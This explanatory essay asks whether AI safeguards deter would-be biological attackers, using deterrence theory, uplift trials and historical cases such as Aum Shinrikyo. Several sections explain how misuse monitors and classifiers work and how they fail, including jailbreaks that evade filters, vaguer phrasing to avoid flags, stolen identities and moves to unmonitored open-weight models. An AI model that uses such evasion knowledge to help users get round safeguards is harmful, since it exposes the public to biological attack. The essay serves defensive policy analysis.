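# Do AI Safeguards Deter People Who Would Misuse Biology?

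## What does it mean to say that AI safeguards deter?

AI safeguards are measures that developers use to keep their models from helping people cause harm. In biology, the fear is that someone will use a chatbot to learn how to make and release a dangerous agent, and deliberately cause an outbreak. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain questions and checking who a customer is, but people with enough time and skill can get around many of them. The deterrence claim is that such a safeguard may still lower the risk, because other people never try, either because they expect to fail or because they fear the police. For example, if ten people would have asked for help with a weapon, and four of them don't try because of a filter they could have bypassed, the developer has six people left to stop.

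The claim that AI safeguards deter misuse is hard to check because nobody keeps a record of the questions people decided not to ask.

### Why developers worry about biology

Biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve beneficial and harmful ends. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warned that models that speed up drug discovery could also help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats and help highly skilled people make weapons. It added that the need for laboratories and materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one. A month earlier Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections and called the step precautionary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to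 new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, and lists this among the year's main developments.

"Could not rule out" is a low bar, and it leaves open how large the uplift is, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus as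 a stand-in. They had no guidance, even on which materials to use. The main measure was whether they finished the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did get further, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis added after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

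This is less reassuring than the headline numbers suggest. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. The work proved much harder, and at the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The models are also well over a year old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), concludes that uplift exists but is mainly in digital work. It cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. It also cites a separate analysis, which argues that the difficulty of hands-on laboratory skill is overrated.

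The trial by Hong and colleagues is less useful as evidence about deterrence, because it measured uplift and did not directly test safeguards. Participants used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous answers, and were paid hourly for approved work, so they had no reason to fear consequences. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. If would-be attackers overrate the models in the same way, some of the people a safeguard deters would have failed anyway, and a count of people deterred would overstate the harm averted.

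### The safeguards in use, and what a user can see

A safeguard can discourage only people who know about it, so it matters which safeguards are visible to users. A safeguard that nobody knows about can still stop a person.

| Safeguard | How it works | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, or to answer them only in general terms | The refusal |
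| Classifiers | Separate models scan requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones | A blocked answer |
| Monitoring | Automated systems, and sometimes staff, review how an account behaves over time | Nothing, apart from what the developer announces |
| Account bans | The developer closes the account | The ban, once it comes |
| Reports to police | The developer passes on the worst cases | The published policy; otherwise nothing until the police act |
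| Identity checks | The user proves who they are before getting access | The check itself, before the first question |
| Trusted-user programmes | Vetted people or institutions get a less restricted model | The application and its conditions |

Some of these measures are more common than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, surveyed them in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). All its member firms named refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs in their safety frameworks, but the Forum still marked identity verification as experimental or proposed.

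Vetting has since spread, mostly as a way to give legitimate scientists access. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) covers programmes built around GPT-Rosalind, a biological research model that the company introduced in April 2026. Trusted institutions get stronger capabilities in exchange for accepting monitoring and the possibility that OpenAI will narrow or revoke their access.

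Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the clearest account of how a layered system works. It covers the protections the company built for models that might significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Classifiers check each exchange as it happens. Slower, more powerful classifiers then search the traffic for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer what its safeguards should block. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole subject, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for others. Staff manually vet customers whose work requires an exemption. Ordinary users encounter only the classifiers directly, though they may read about the other measures.

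Some safeguards are invisible to users. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model does badly on the subject. The Frontier Model Forum also lists throttling, a proposal to slow down suspicious users or give them useless answers without their noticing. Throttling that works as designed cannot deter, because the user thinks everything is normal.

### Four things that can happen

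Take a former biology student with a grudge, a paid chatbot account and half an idea about making a pathogen.

Safeguards can affect someone who wants to use an AI model to misuse biology in four ways. The person may never ask the model for help, because they have read that the company monitors for misuse and they fear arrest. They may ask but get nothing they can use, because the model refuses or a classifier blocks the exchange. They may be caught if a monitor flags their account and a reviewer reads the exchange, in which case the company bans them and perhaps calls the police. Or they may turn to a rival company's chatbot, a textbook, another kind of weapon, or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, so that its developer can neither monitor nor ban them.

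In the plain sense of the word, a safeguard deters the student only if it leads him not to ask. A classifier that blocks his request is a technical barrier, and would have blocked it whatever he believed beforehand. Catching him stops him, and may deter others who hear about it. If he goes elsewhere, the safeguard has displaced him. This does some good if he settles for a much weaker model, but may do harm if he finds an equally capable one that nobody monitors, because the one company in a position to notice him no longer can.

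Real cases would be messier. The student might try for a week, be refused repeatedly and conclude that it is hopeless, in which case the safeguards discouraged him by first blocking him. Or he might carry on but ask fewer and vaguer questions for fear of setting off an alarm. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, which means the person still offends, but less often or more cautiously. That caution can slow him down but also make him harder to spot.

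The outcomes also leave different evidence. A developer's logs record blocked requests and banned accounts, but they contain no trace of a student who gave up the idea, one who downloaded an open-weight model, or one who never had the idea. A fall in flagged requests might therefore mean that deterrence is working, that the worst users have moved to other models, or that they have learned to phrase requests so that they aren't flagged.

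### Denial and punishment

A safeguard can discourage the student in two ways. In deterrence by denial, he does not try because he expects to get nothing, or expects success to take more weeks of work than he is willing to put in. In deterrence by punishment, he does not try because he thinks he would probably be caught and punished, even though the model might well answer him.

Refusals and classifiers are suited to deterrence by denial, while monitoring, reports to police and identity checks are suited to deterrence by punishment because they link a question to an identifiable person. Bans are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes their purpose as cutting off access to Claude, which is denial, and losing a chatbot account is a punishment that would hardly deter someone contemplating mass murder.

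Both kinds of deterrence depend on what a person believes, and those beliefs may have little to do with the system he faces. Anthropic publicly challenged testers to get past an earlier version of its classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. It found that 339 testers succeeded on the first question and only four succeeded on all eight. Those four spent an estimated average of 50 hours each. That much skilled work is a technical barrier to anyone who makes the attempt, but it deters only a person who knows about it, or guesses at something like it, before he starts. A person can also be deterred by a safeguard that does not exist, as when a student wrongly believes that police officers read every chat.

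### Who makes the claim, and how firmly

In a single table entry, the Frontier Model Forum writes that linking use of a model to a verified identity creates accountability and "may deter users from attempting illicit activities". It offers no evidence for this, and it acknowledges in the same entry that people can pass the check with stolen identities. This matters because people determined enough to steal an identity are the ones it is most important to stop. The Forum also writes that open refusals may push malicious users to vary their methods, which would make misuse less visible.

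Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, goes much further and treats deterrence as the point of security in general. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025) argues that vulnerabilities will always exist, so defenders should raise the difficulty, expense and risk of attacks until adversaries "either avoid them or fail in their attempt". Difficulty and expense deter by denial, while risk deters by punishment. ARI rightly distinguishes the "actual or perceived" burden, since only the perceived burden can keep someone from starting. But it supports its argument by analogy to password theft, benefit fraud and burglary, and does not estimate how many adversaries would avoid an attack and how many would attempt it and fail.

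ARI's only calculation covers how often attacks would fail. Five layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through 0.001%, provided that the layers fail independently. That assumption is generous, because a single jailbreak may fool several filters at once. ARI also concedes that layered AI defences raise the difficulty and cost of an attack but not the risk of punishment. This probably understates their effect. OpenAI tells users that it may investigate them and, in egregious cases, notify the police, which gives users who believe it a reason to fear punishment.

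OpenAI describes its approach there as prevention and does not argue that safeguards deter. It withholds details that could help people evade them. Anthropic comes a little closer to arguing for deterrence. Its 2025 safeguards report aims for "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to a weapon and says explicitly that safeguards need not be 100% effective. The company expected a good, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Two of its supporting arguments concern people's choices. Someone who buys a jailbreak on the black market runs an extra risk of detection, and because the classifiers block only a narrow range of subjects, few people with innocent purposes have a motive to break them. Anthropic measured neither effect. By September 2026 it was reporting that sophisticated and persistent actors "continuously test our safeguards",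 so at least some people are not deterred. That report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven areas of misuse, including biology.

The Frontier Model Forum describes technical safeguards as measures to prevent users from getting harmful help from a model. It modelled this definition on one from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. The definition does not include discouraging users from asking.

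Some developers' statements are in tension with the idea that a safeguard is good enough even if some people get past it. OpenAI's head of safety told Axios that the company needs something like "near perfection" (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). If one successful attack could kill a great many people, turning away most of those who might try is not much comfort. It is still better than turning away none, and a developer could require near perfection for release while treating deterrence as a bonus.

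OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for releasing dangerous models, treats deterrence in roughly this way. To show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm, staff may argue that the model resists attempts to extract the capability, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. The framework lists identity checks under trust and gives their purpose as "traceability". The tests it suggests include how often hired attackers succeed, how quickly the company patches a known jailbreak and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. None of these would count a person who considered asking the model for help and decided against it.

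## How could a safeguard that can be beaten stop someone from trying?

Someone who thinks about asking an AI model for help with a weapon, and then drops the idea, has judged that trying is not worth it. A short inequality captures that judgement. The person tries only if

sV − qF − c > A

Here s is the person's estimate of their chance of success, V is what success would be worth to them, q is their estimate of their chance of getting caught, F is how bad the penalty would be, and c is the effort and expense of trying. A is the value of their next best option, which might be using another chatbot, planning another kind of attack or not attacking at all.

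Suppose the former biology student values success at 100, prison at −50 and the effort of trying at −4. He thinks he has a 10% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting caught, so the attempt is worth 10 − 2.5 − 4, or 3.5. If his next best option is worth 2, he tries. He would give up if he came to think that his chance of success was only 5%, which would make the attempt worth −1.5. He would also give up if he put his chance of getting caught at 10% (making the attempt worth 1) or the effort at −6 (making it worth 1.5). A safeguard that he could beat might still change any of these estimates.

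Suppose instead that he is consumed by hatred and success is worth 1,000 to him. After any one of the same three changes, the attempt is still worth more than 40 to him. He would give up only if he thought his chance of success was below about 0.85%. A beatable safeguard therefore deters people who are wavering, so its value as a deterrent depends on how many of the dangerous people are.

### What a safeguard can change

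Refusals and classifiers lower s, the chance that the whole plan works. The model's help is only one part of the plan, so the size of the effect depends on how much the student thinks he needs the model. Even a perfect filter hardly changes s if he believes he could manage with textbooks, but an imperfect one may be enough to deter him if he believes a chatbot is his only way past the hard steps. The second belief may be common, given that the participants without AI in the trial by Hong and colleagues grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

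A safeguard can also lower s by making the answers less trustworthy. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal by the AI safety group Redwood Research from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, suggests passing moderately suspicious requests to a weaker model that could not help much. A user who knows about this cannot tell whether a fluent answer came from the capable model, and he could lose weeks in the laboratory by following a wrong one.

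Monitoring, identity checks and reports to police raise q. In Redwood's plan, customers who want a model with strong biological knowledge have to submit identification such as a passport. Several different AI monitors score their requests, and experts read the most suspicious, perhaps 1%. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the developer permanently bans the customer and refers them to the FBI. The passport makes it hard for a banned customer to open a second account, and it gives investigators a name.

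Some safeguards mainly raise c by making misuse take more effort. The four people who beat all of Anthropic's test questions each needed about 50 hours. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that identity checks deter misuse because bad actors would have to get past them to gain access, and again after each ban. Their argument is about effort, while the Frontier Model Forum's argument about accountability is about the risk of getting caught. The difference matters for someone with a stolen identity, who has made the effort once and then has much less reason to fear that the police will find him. Hendrycks and colleagues don't test their claim either.

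No safeguard changes V, and developers have little influence over F because the law sets the penalties for biological attacks, which are already severe. Redwood would add lawsuits and temporary bans for close associates, but these are minor compared with prison.

A higher chance of getting caught, q, can deter in two ways. It raises the expected penalty, and it lowers the expected gain because someone caught early also fails. If r is the chance that the plan would work without intervention, and capture always comes in time to stop the attack, then the chance of success is s = (1 − q)r. The example above ignored this second effect, but it matters a great deal for people who do not fear punishment.

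### Where the beliefs come from

The student acts on what he believes s and q to be, so doubling a developer's true detection rate deters nobody if nobody notices. The blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes two findings from a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. Novices and people who have never offended rate the chance of punishment higher than experienced offenders do, and people's estimates of the risk change with their own success or failure at avoiding capture.

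This suggests deterrence is strongest before the first request. The novices a model could help most may also be those who most overestimate how closely the company is watching. But if the student sends ten requests and nothing happens, he will probably conclude that nobody is watching, even if a monitor flagged the third one and a reviewer will read it tomorrow.

A change in belief does not always change behaviour. In *Deterrence*, a 2017 chapter that restates the 2013 review, Nagin describes a study of young American men who had become old enough for adult court. Their estimates of the risk of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but the researcher found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

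### Certainty and severity

The theory comes partly from military strategy and partly from the economics of crime. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished denial from punishment in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), a book about Cold War strategy. In the inequality, denial affects s and c, and punishment affects q and F.

Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) applied the economist's usual account of choice to crime. A person commits a crime if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker did not assume that offenders have perfect knowledge or calculate instantly, but he held that they differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motivation. That is more plausible for burglars than for someone who wants to start an epidemic. The model can accommodate such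 a person by assuming he places an enormous value on success, but then ordinary deterrents hardly affect him.

In the inequality, doubling the chance of getting caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts believe the chance of conviction matters more. He showed that in his framework this is true only of offenders who like risk. Someone who is indifferent to risk would see no difference between a 1% chance of fifty years in prison and a 50% chance of one year, while someone who enjoys gambling would prefer the first. Becker argued that if offenders were indifferent to risk, society would do best to catch very few and punish them very harshly, because police and courts are expensive.

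The evidence since then favours certainty, and specifically the certainty of getting caught. Nagin reviews five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing:

- In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines.
- Californians who faced 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, a moderate effect for such an enormous penalty.
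- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
- Young people in Florida did not commit detectably fewer crimes when they turned 18 and faced adult sentences.
- The study of young men and car theft also found no deterrent effect.

Policing has a better record. When researchers roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen crime hot spots in Minneapolis, calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

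Nagin's explanation is that the arrest itself does much of the harm to an offender. Friends and family find out, and the person may lose their job, whatever sentence follows. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Nagin's review, calls the certainty of getting caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) also puts likelihood first, followed by speed and then severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, which researchers have rarely studied, and points out that some people would rather get a punishment over with.

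This is fairly encouraging for AI developers, because they can affect the chance of getting caught, while they have almost no influence over criminal sentences. But getting caught has to have unpleasant consequences, and even with an instant and certain ban, the student would lose only a chatbot subscription.

Nagin also distinguishes between police who catch offenders afterwards and police whose presence prevents the crime, whom he calls sentinels. He thinks that most of the deterrence from policing comes from sentinels, and that there is little strong evidence that catching people afterwards deters crime. A visible warning that a conversation is under review resembles a sentinel, but a report to the police three weeks later does so only if people hear about it.

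Nagin's evidence is about theft, robbery, drug markets and unpaid fines, and it may not apply to someone misusing a chatbot at home. That looks more like fraud, which police patrols do little to prevent. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected.

### Can anyone deter a terrorist?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts doubted that terrorists could be deterred. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager, 2024), which Trager first published with Dessislava Zagorcheva in the mid-2000s, collects their statements. For example, the Bush administration claimed that traditional deterrence "will not work against a terrorist enemy", and a study by RAND, an American research institute, called the concept of deterrence "too limiting and too naïve" for the war on terrorism.

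*Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002) is more hopeful than the quotation suggests. Davis and Jenkins thought that al-Qaeda's leaders were probably beyond deterrence in general and that the United States would have to destroy the organisation, but they objected to treating deterrence as all or nothing. A terrorist who will never give up violence may still abandon a particular attack because it looks too risky. Al-Qaeda also depended on many people besides its leaders, including wealthy financiers with families, comfortable homes and reputations to lose. Similarly, an AI safeguard might deter a friend from lending his verified account, even if it does not deter the person who asked for it.

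Davis and Jenkins say that even hardened terrorists have historically disliked operational risk, and they conclude that "decidedly imperfect" defences can help to deter. To lower V, they also suggested encouraging public discussion in the Middle East of how an infectious disease released in the United States would spread to the region and kill huge numbers of people there. This suggestion was controversial even within their own research team.

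Later RAND work put more weight on perception. The researchers, quoted in the online publication E-International Relations, wrote that security policies deter chiefly by changing how terrorists see the gains, the costs and the uncertainty. Morral and Jackson (2009), in *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, warn that deterrence is poorly measured and understood. They also warn that attackers adapt, so successfully protecting one target can increase the danger to another that the defender values just as much.

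In a footnote, Davis and Jenkins distinguish two kinds of imperfect defence. A defence with "open doors", gaps that an attacker can find and use every time, might not deter at all. One that fails at random might deter substantially even if it fails often, because the attacker never knows whether an attempt will get through. An AI monitor could be imperfect in either way.

### Sixty requests

Suppose a monitor has a 2% chance of detecting any one dangerous request. The student might accept that risk once. But if he needs to make 60 requests, and each carries an independent 2% risk, his chance of escaping every time is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, so the monitor has about a 70% chance of detecting him at least once. If the chance per request is 0.5%, the chance of detecting him at least once is about 26%. In general, with a chance d per request and n independent requests, the chance of at least one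 detection is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Chance of detection per request | After 10 requests | After 60 requests | After 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 26% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 70% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 99.4% |

Redwood Research relies on this arithmetic, and the last figure in the table is its own example. It assumes that a would-be bioterrorist needs at least hundreds of requests, and possibly thousands, because the danger lies in getting the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. It concedes that a few brilliant answers, obtained in 1 to 30 requests, might be enough, but it doubts that such use would help much. If it is wrong about that, monitoring is far weaker, because five requests with a 2% chance of detection each give only about a 10% chance overall. Monitoring is also weaker if a model does more work per request, because the monitor gets fewer chances to detect misuse.

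The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent. They may not be, because a jailbreak that hides one request from the monitor will probably hide the next one too. Suppose a developer's tests show that its monitor detects 2% of dangerous requests on average. If every attacker runs a 2% risk on each request, the monitor detects 70% of them within 60 requests. But the average would also be 2% if 98% of attackers had a jailbreak that always works and the monitor detected the rest immediately, and then it would detect only 2% of attackers within 60 requests. If half of the attackers had a perfect jailbreak and the others ran a 4% risk on each request, the average would again be 2%, and the monitor would detect about 46% of attackers within 60 requests.

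So a detection rate for single requests is a poor measure of a persistent attacker's risk of being caught. Developers need to test long series of requests from the same person. Redwood Research proposes that hired attackers who know the general design should face a very high chance of detection if they make about 50 varied requests. To make the monitor's failures more random, it also suggests using several different monitoring models, varying which of them check a given request, and randomly paraphrasing or leaving out parts of the text before they see it. Human reviewers can also read a random sample of requests. This seems especially useful because the student cannot control which requests a person reads, and a trick that fools a model may look absurd to a biologist. A reviewer could still miss a request that resembles ordinary research.

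Even then, detection by a monitor is only the first step towards arrest. If reviewers correctly identify half of the people the monitor detects, and the police reach half of those in time, the 70% falls to 17.5%. These fractions are invented, but each further step can only lower the percentage.

The student will not know any of these figures. If the true risk is 2% per request, he has an 82% chance of getting through his first ten requests undetected. He may well conclude that nobody is checking his requests, when he has only been lucky. The monitor would then no longer deter him, though it would still be a technical barrier and would probably catch him if he carried on.

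### People it would not deter

A safeguard can put the student off only if he knows or suspects that it exists, believes that it might work against him, and cares about failing or getting caught. For each condition, critics of deterrence can point to people who don't meet it.

Many people will not know how AI companies enforce their rules. According to the National Institute of Justice, harsher sentences fail to deter partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, and it would be surprising if they knew more about AI companies' enforcement policies. A defender of deterrence can reply that the student does not need the details, because a vague sense that "they must be watching for this" is enough. He would also learn about the safeguards from a refusal, but only after asking, so a refusal could discourage a second attempt but not the first.

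Others know about the safeguard and are sure they can beat it. This overconfidence raises s and lowers q, and a policy announcement is unlikely to correct it. Repeated failure might, if the student is confident but impatient. Wasson and Bluesteen (2017), in *Cognitive Defense*, argue that less sophisticated attackers settle for a plan that seems good enough instead of searching for the best one. They respond more to a lack of opportunity than to threats, because they have few resources to get around an obstacle and little to lose. If so, refusals should deter an amateur more than the prospect of arrest does.

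That argument supports less than it seems to, because Wasson and Bluesteen consider how to steer people who have already decided to attack someone away from a particular target. Similarly, an amateur who readily gives up on one chatbot may switch to another. Wasson and Bluesteen also draw on psychology and research about burglars, and their applications are hypothetical.

The hardest person to deter is one who intends to die. He doesn't fear prison, so F is zero. But he still wants the attack to work, so he fears being caught before he can carry it out. With s = (1 − q)r, the attempt is worth (1 − q)rV − c to him. If he believes he has a 70% chance of being caught beforehand, the gain he expects, before subtracting c, falls by 70%. Davis and Jenkins similarly argue that, for suicide attackers, dying in a failed mission lacks the appeal of dying in a spectacular success.

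There is little hard evidence that this fear keeps people from trying. START (2012), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, reviewed the literature on deterring violent extremist groups by denial. It found only anecdotal support for the idea that denying a group its ultimate objectives matters more than foiling individual attacks. It found no studies of whether governments can deter a group by making it doubt that successful attacks would achieve its goals. Stronger defences at airports and embassies had not stopped al-Qaeda from attempting attacks, and studies of airport security found that terrorists often switched to other targets or methods. Failed attacks can also help a group by bringing it publicity.

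A failed attempt to misuse a chatbot probably brings less publicity than a failed bombing, since it may leave only a closed account and a transcript. Early failure is therefore less attractive to someone who wants an audience, although a trial could still give him one. The prospect of less publicity does not deter someone who cares only about killing people. If he fears that one company will stop him early, he has good reason to look for a model that nobody monitors.

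## Who tries to misuse biology, and what has put them off?

The former biology student is invented, but real people have tried to misuse biology. They had very different aims, and some cared far more than others about getting caught. Seth Carus, a researcher at the US National Defense University, searched public sources for every case since 1900 in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998), with its later revisions, lists 269 alleged cases up to the end of 2000. Leaving aside covert action by states, he could confirm 180.

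| What the person or group did | Terrorists | Criminals | Other or uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent only | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or staged a hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

About three quarters of these cases were threats and hoaxes, many of them letters that falsely claimed to contain anthrax. Hoaxers don't need a biological agent or expert advice, so a chatbot's biological safeguards hardly affect them. In the other 43 cases, ordinary criminals outnumbered terrorists by about two to one. The criminals also had smaller aims. Carus lists 17 criminal cases in which the goal was to murder particular people, and none in which it was mass murder.

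Only one of the terrorist attacks in the survey verifiably made anyone ill. In September 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a large commune in rural Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with a bacterium that commonly causes food poisoning. They wanted to make people in a nearby town too sick to vote in an upcoming election. About 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

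### What each kind of actor fears

Novices working alone or in small groups have little room for error. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, considers groups of one to five people with at most an undergraduate degree, a basic home laboratory and a budget of between $10,000 and $1 million. They can pay for only a few failed attempts, and nobody takes over if the police arrest them. They also most need a chatbot's help, so a refusal should hinder them more than anyone else.

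A novice's fears depend on his goals. Someone who plans to kill a spouse or a rival usually hopes to get away with it. Carus found that biological agents attracted such people mainly because they expected the death to look natural. A chatbot company that keeps such a murderer's questions under his real name takes away the advantage he wanted, so he should be easy to deter if he thinks of the record before he types.

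The risk of being reported apparently doesn't deter everyone. In November 2026 a man from Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him. PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that the matter led to a police investigation. The poison may not have been biological, but if the allegation is true, she put an incriminating plan into a commercial product whose owner tells users that it may report them.

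Criminal cases often reveal little about motive. In October 2026 a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a 34-year-old man for possessing ricin, a plant toxin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*). An indictment is only an accusation, and possession alone does not show whom he meant to harm, if anyone. In a similar 1995 case described by Carus, an Arkansas survivalist facing ricin charges killed himself before anyone established why he had the toxin. Carus could not determine the objective in 88 of the 180 confirmed cases.

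A few people want to kill on a huge scale. The two founders of a group called R.I.S.E. hoped to wipe out most of the human race so that humanity could start over. Such people, like suicide attackers, may fear being caught before they attack but not going to prison afterward.

Unlike a novice, a trained insider has the skills and may have the pathogen, so he can overcome many technical difficulties and hardly needs a chatbot. But he could also lose his career and colleagues, and his employer knows who he is. The most important example is Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government and had access to secure laboratories. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that Ivins alone was responsible, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy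 at West Point. Ivins died in 2008 without standing trial, and Righetti calls him only a suspect.

If the FBI was right, Ivins wanted to avoid blame. The letters included the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great", which pointed investigators towards Islamist terrorists a few weeks after September 11. So he still cared about punishment but apparently thought he could escape it, and his authorised access gave him an innocent reason to handle the agent.

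Carus records another insider, a Japanese doctor named Mitsuru Suzuki, who allegedly infected patients and other medical staff because he was angry about his treatment as a trainee, and perhaps also to get cases for his own research. A hospital or laboratory would have vouched for either man. Identity checks and trusted-user programmes are therefore poor at keeping insiders out, and might even give them a less restricted model. These measures could still deter an insider by reminding him that each request can be traced to him, but only if he expects someone to check.

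Organised groups are far more able than individuals to replace equipment, recruit people and survive years of failure. Righetti estimates that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. A group's leaders mostly fear a police raid or a defector, because either could end the project.

States can spend the most on biological weapons. Righetti gives cost estimates of $30 million for South Africa's programme, $80 million for Iraq's and $35 billion for the Soviet Union's. A government has to worry about exposure and retaliation by other governments, but its scientists do not fear the local police. The government can also run its own AI models. One of its scientists might use a commercial chatbot for convenience, but losing the account would only be an annoyance.

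### Aum Shinrikyo and the police

Aum is the best case for studying how fear affects a weapons programme, because several of its senior members later explained their decisions. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed them in Tokyo, some in prison, and exchanged letters with them for years. Their findings appear in *オウム真理教* (2012), the Japanese edition of a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

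The cult began as a yoga school in the 1980s and came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world. In the spring of 1990 it made dozens of attempts to spread what it thought was a deadly toxin, but nobody fell ill or noticed. That October the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but its leaders assumed a raid was coming, so they dismantled the plant and removed every trace of their chemical and biological work.

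The biological programme did not restart until 1992, and fear was only part of the reason. Leaders ran most of the weapons work themselves, and the arrests kept them busy with lawsuits and a bitter dispute with local villagers. The dispute also strengthened their belief that they were victims of a conspiracy.

Fear of detection also affected how the cult worked. Its chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, considered ordering anthrax from an American culture collection, an institution that stores and supplies microbes, but the cult decided against it because investigators might trace the order. It tried to steal some from a laboratory, failed, and then got a harmless strain used in animal vaccines from a sympathiser. When the cult sprayed its product from a building in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell and the police came to ask questions, so Aum moved the work to the countryside.

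The order Endo avoided placing is especially relevant to AI safeguards. He still pursued anthrax, but the prospect of a paper trail pushed him towards a source that gave him the wrong material. A count of people who abandoned their plans would miss this effect. Someone who is afraid to ask a monitored chatbot a direct question, and relies on a weaker source instead, might lose just as much. But fear does not explain the whole failure. Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation specialist who worked on the early stages of the CNAS study, thinks several other obstacles would have stopped Aum even with a dangerous strain. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, he points out that the group's leading biologist had studied viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria.

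By 1994 Aum had turned to nerve gas, with more success. That June it killed eight people in Matsumoto while trying to murder judges who were about to rule on a case involving the cult. Then, on 1 January 1995, the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported on its front page that investigators had found sarin residue in the soil outside an Aum building, as the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan recounts. The cult's leaders had expected a leak some day, but not so soon. They ordered their followers to destroy the nerve agents, illegal drugs and biological material. One of the men responsible remembered not sleeping for the first three days. Others covered the chemical plant with plastic sheeting and put a statue of the Buddha at the entrance. The clean-up lasted until the end of February.

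Aum later made sarin again. After a fingerprint linked a member to a kidnapping, the police planned a raid for 22 March, and Aum found out. On 18 March its leaders planned an attack on the Tokyo subway. A member had kept back an ingredient for sarin, and the cult's chemist hurriedly used it to make a new batch. On 20 March five members released the sarin on trains that ran near the police headquarters, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Japan's Ministry of Justice says in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* that the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered the attack to prevent the raid.

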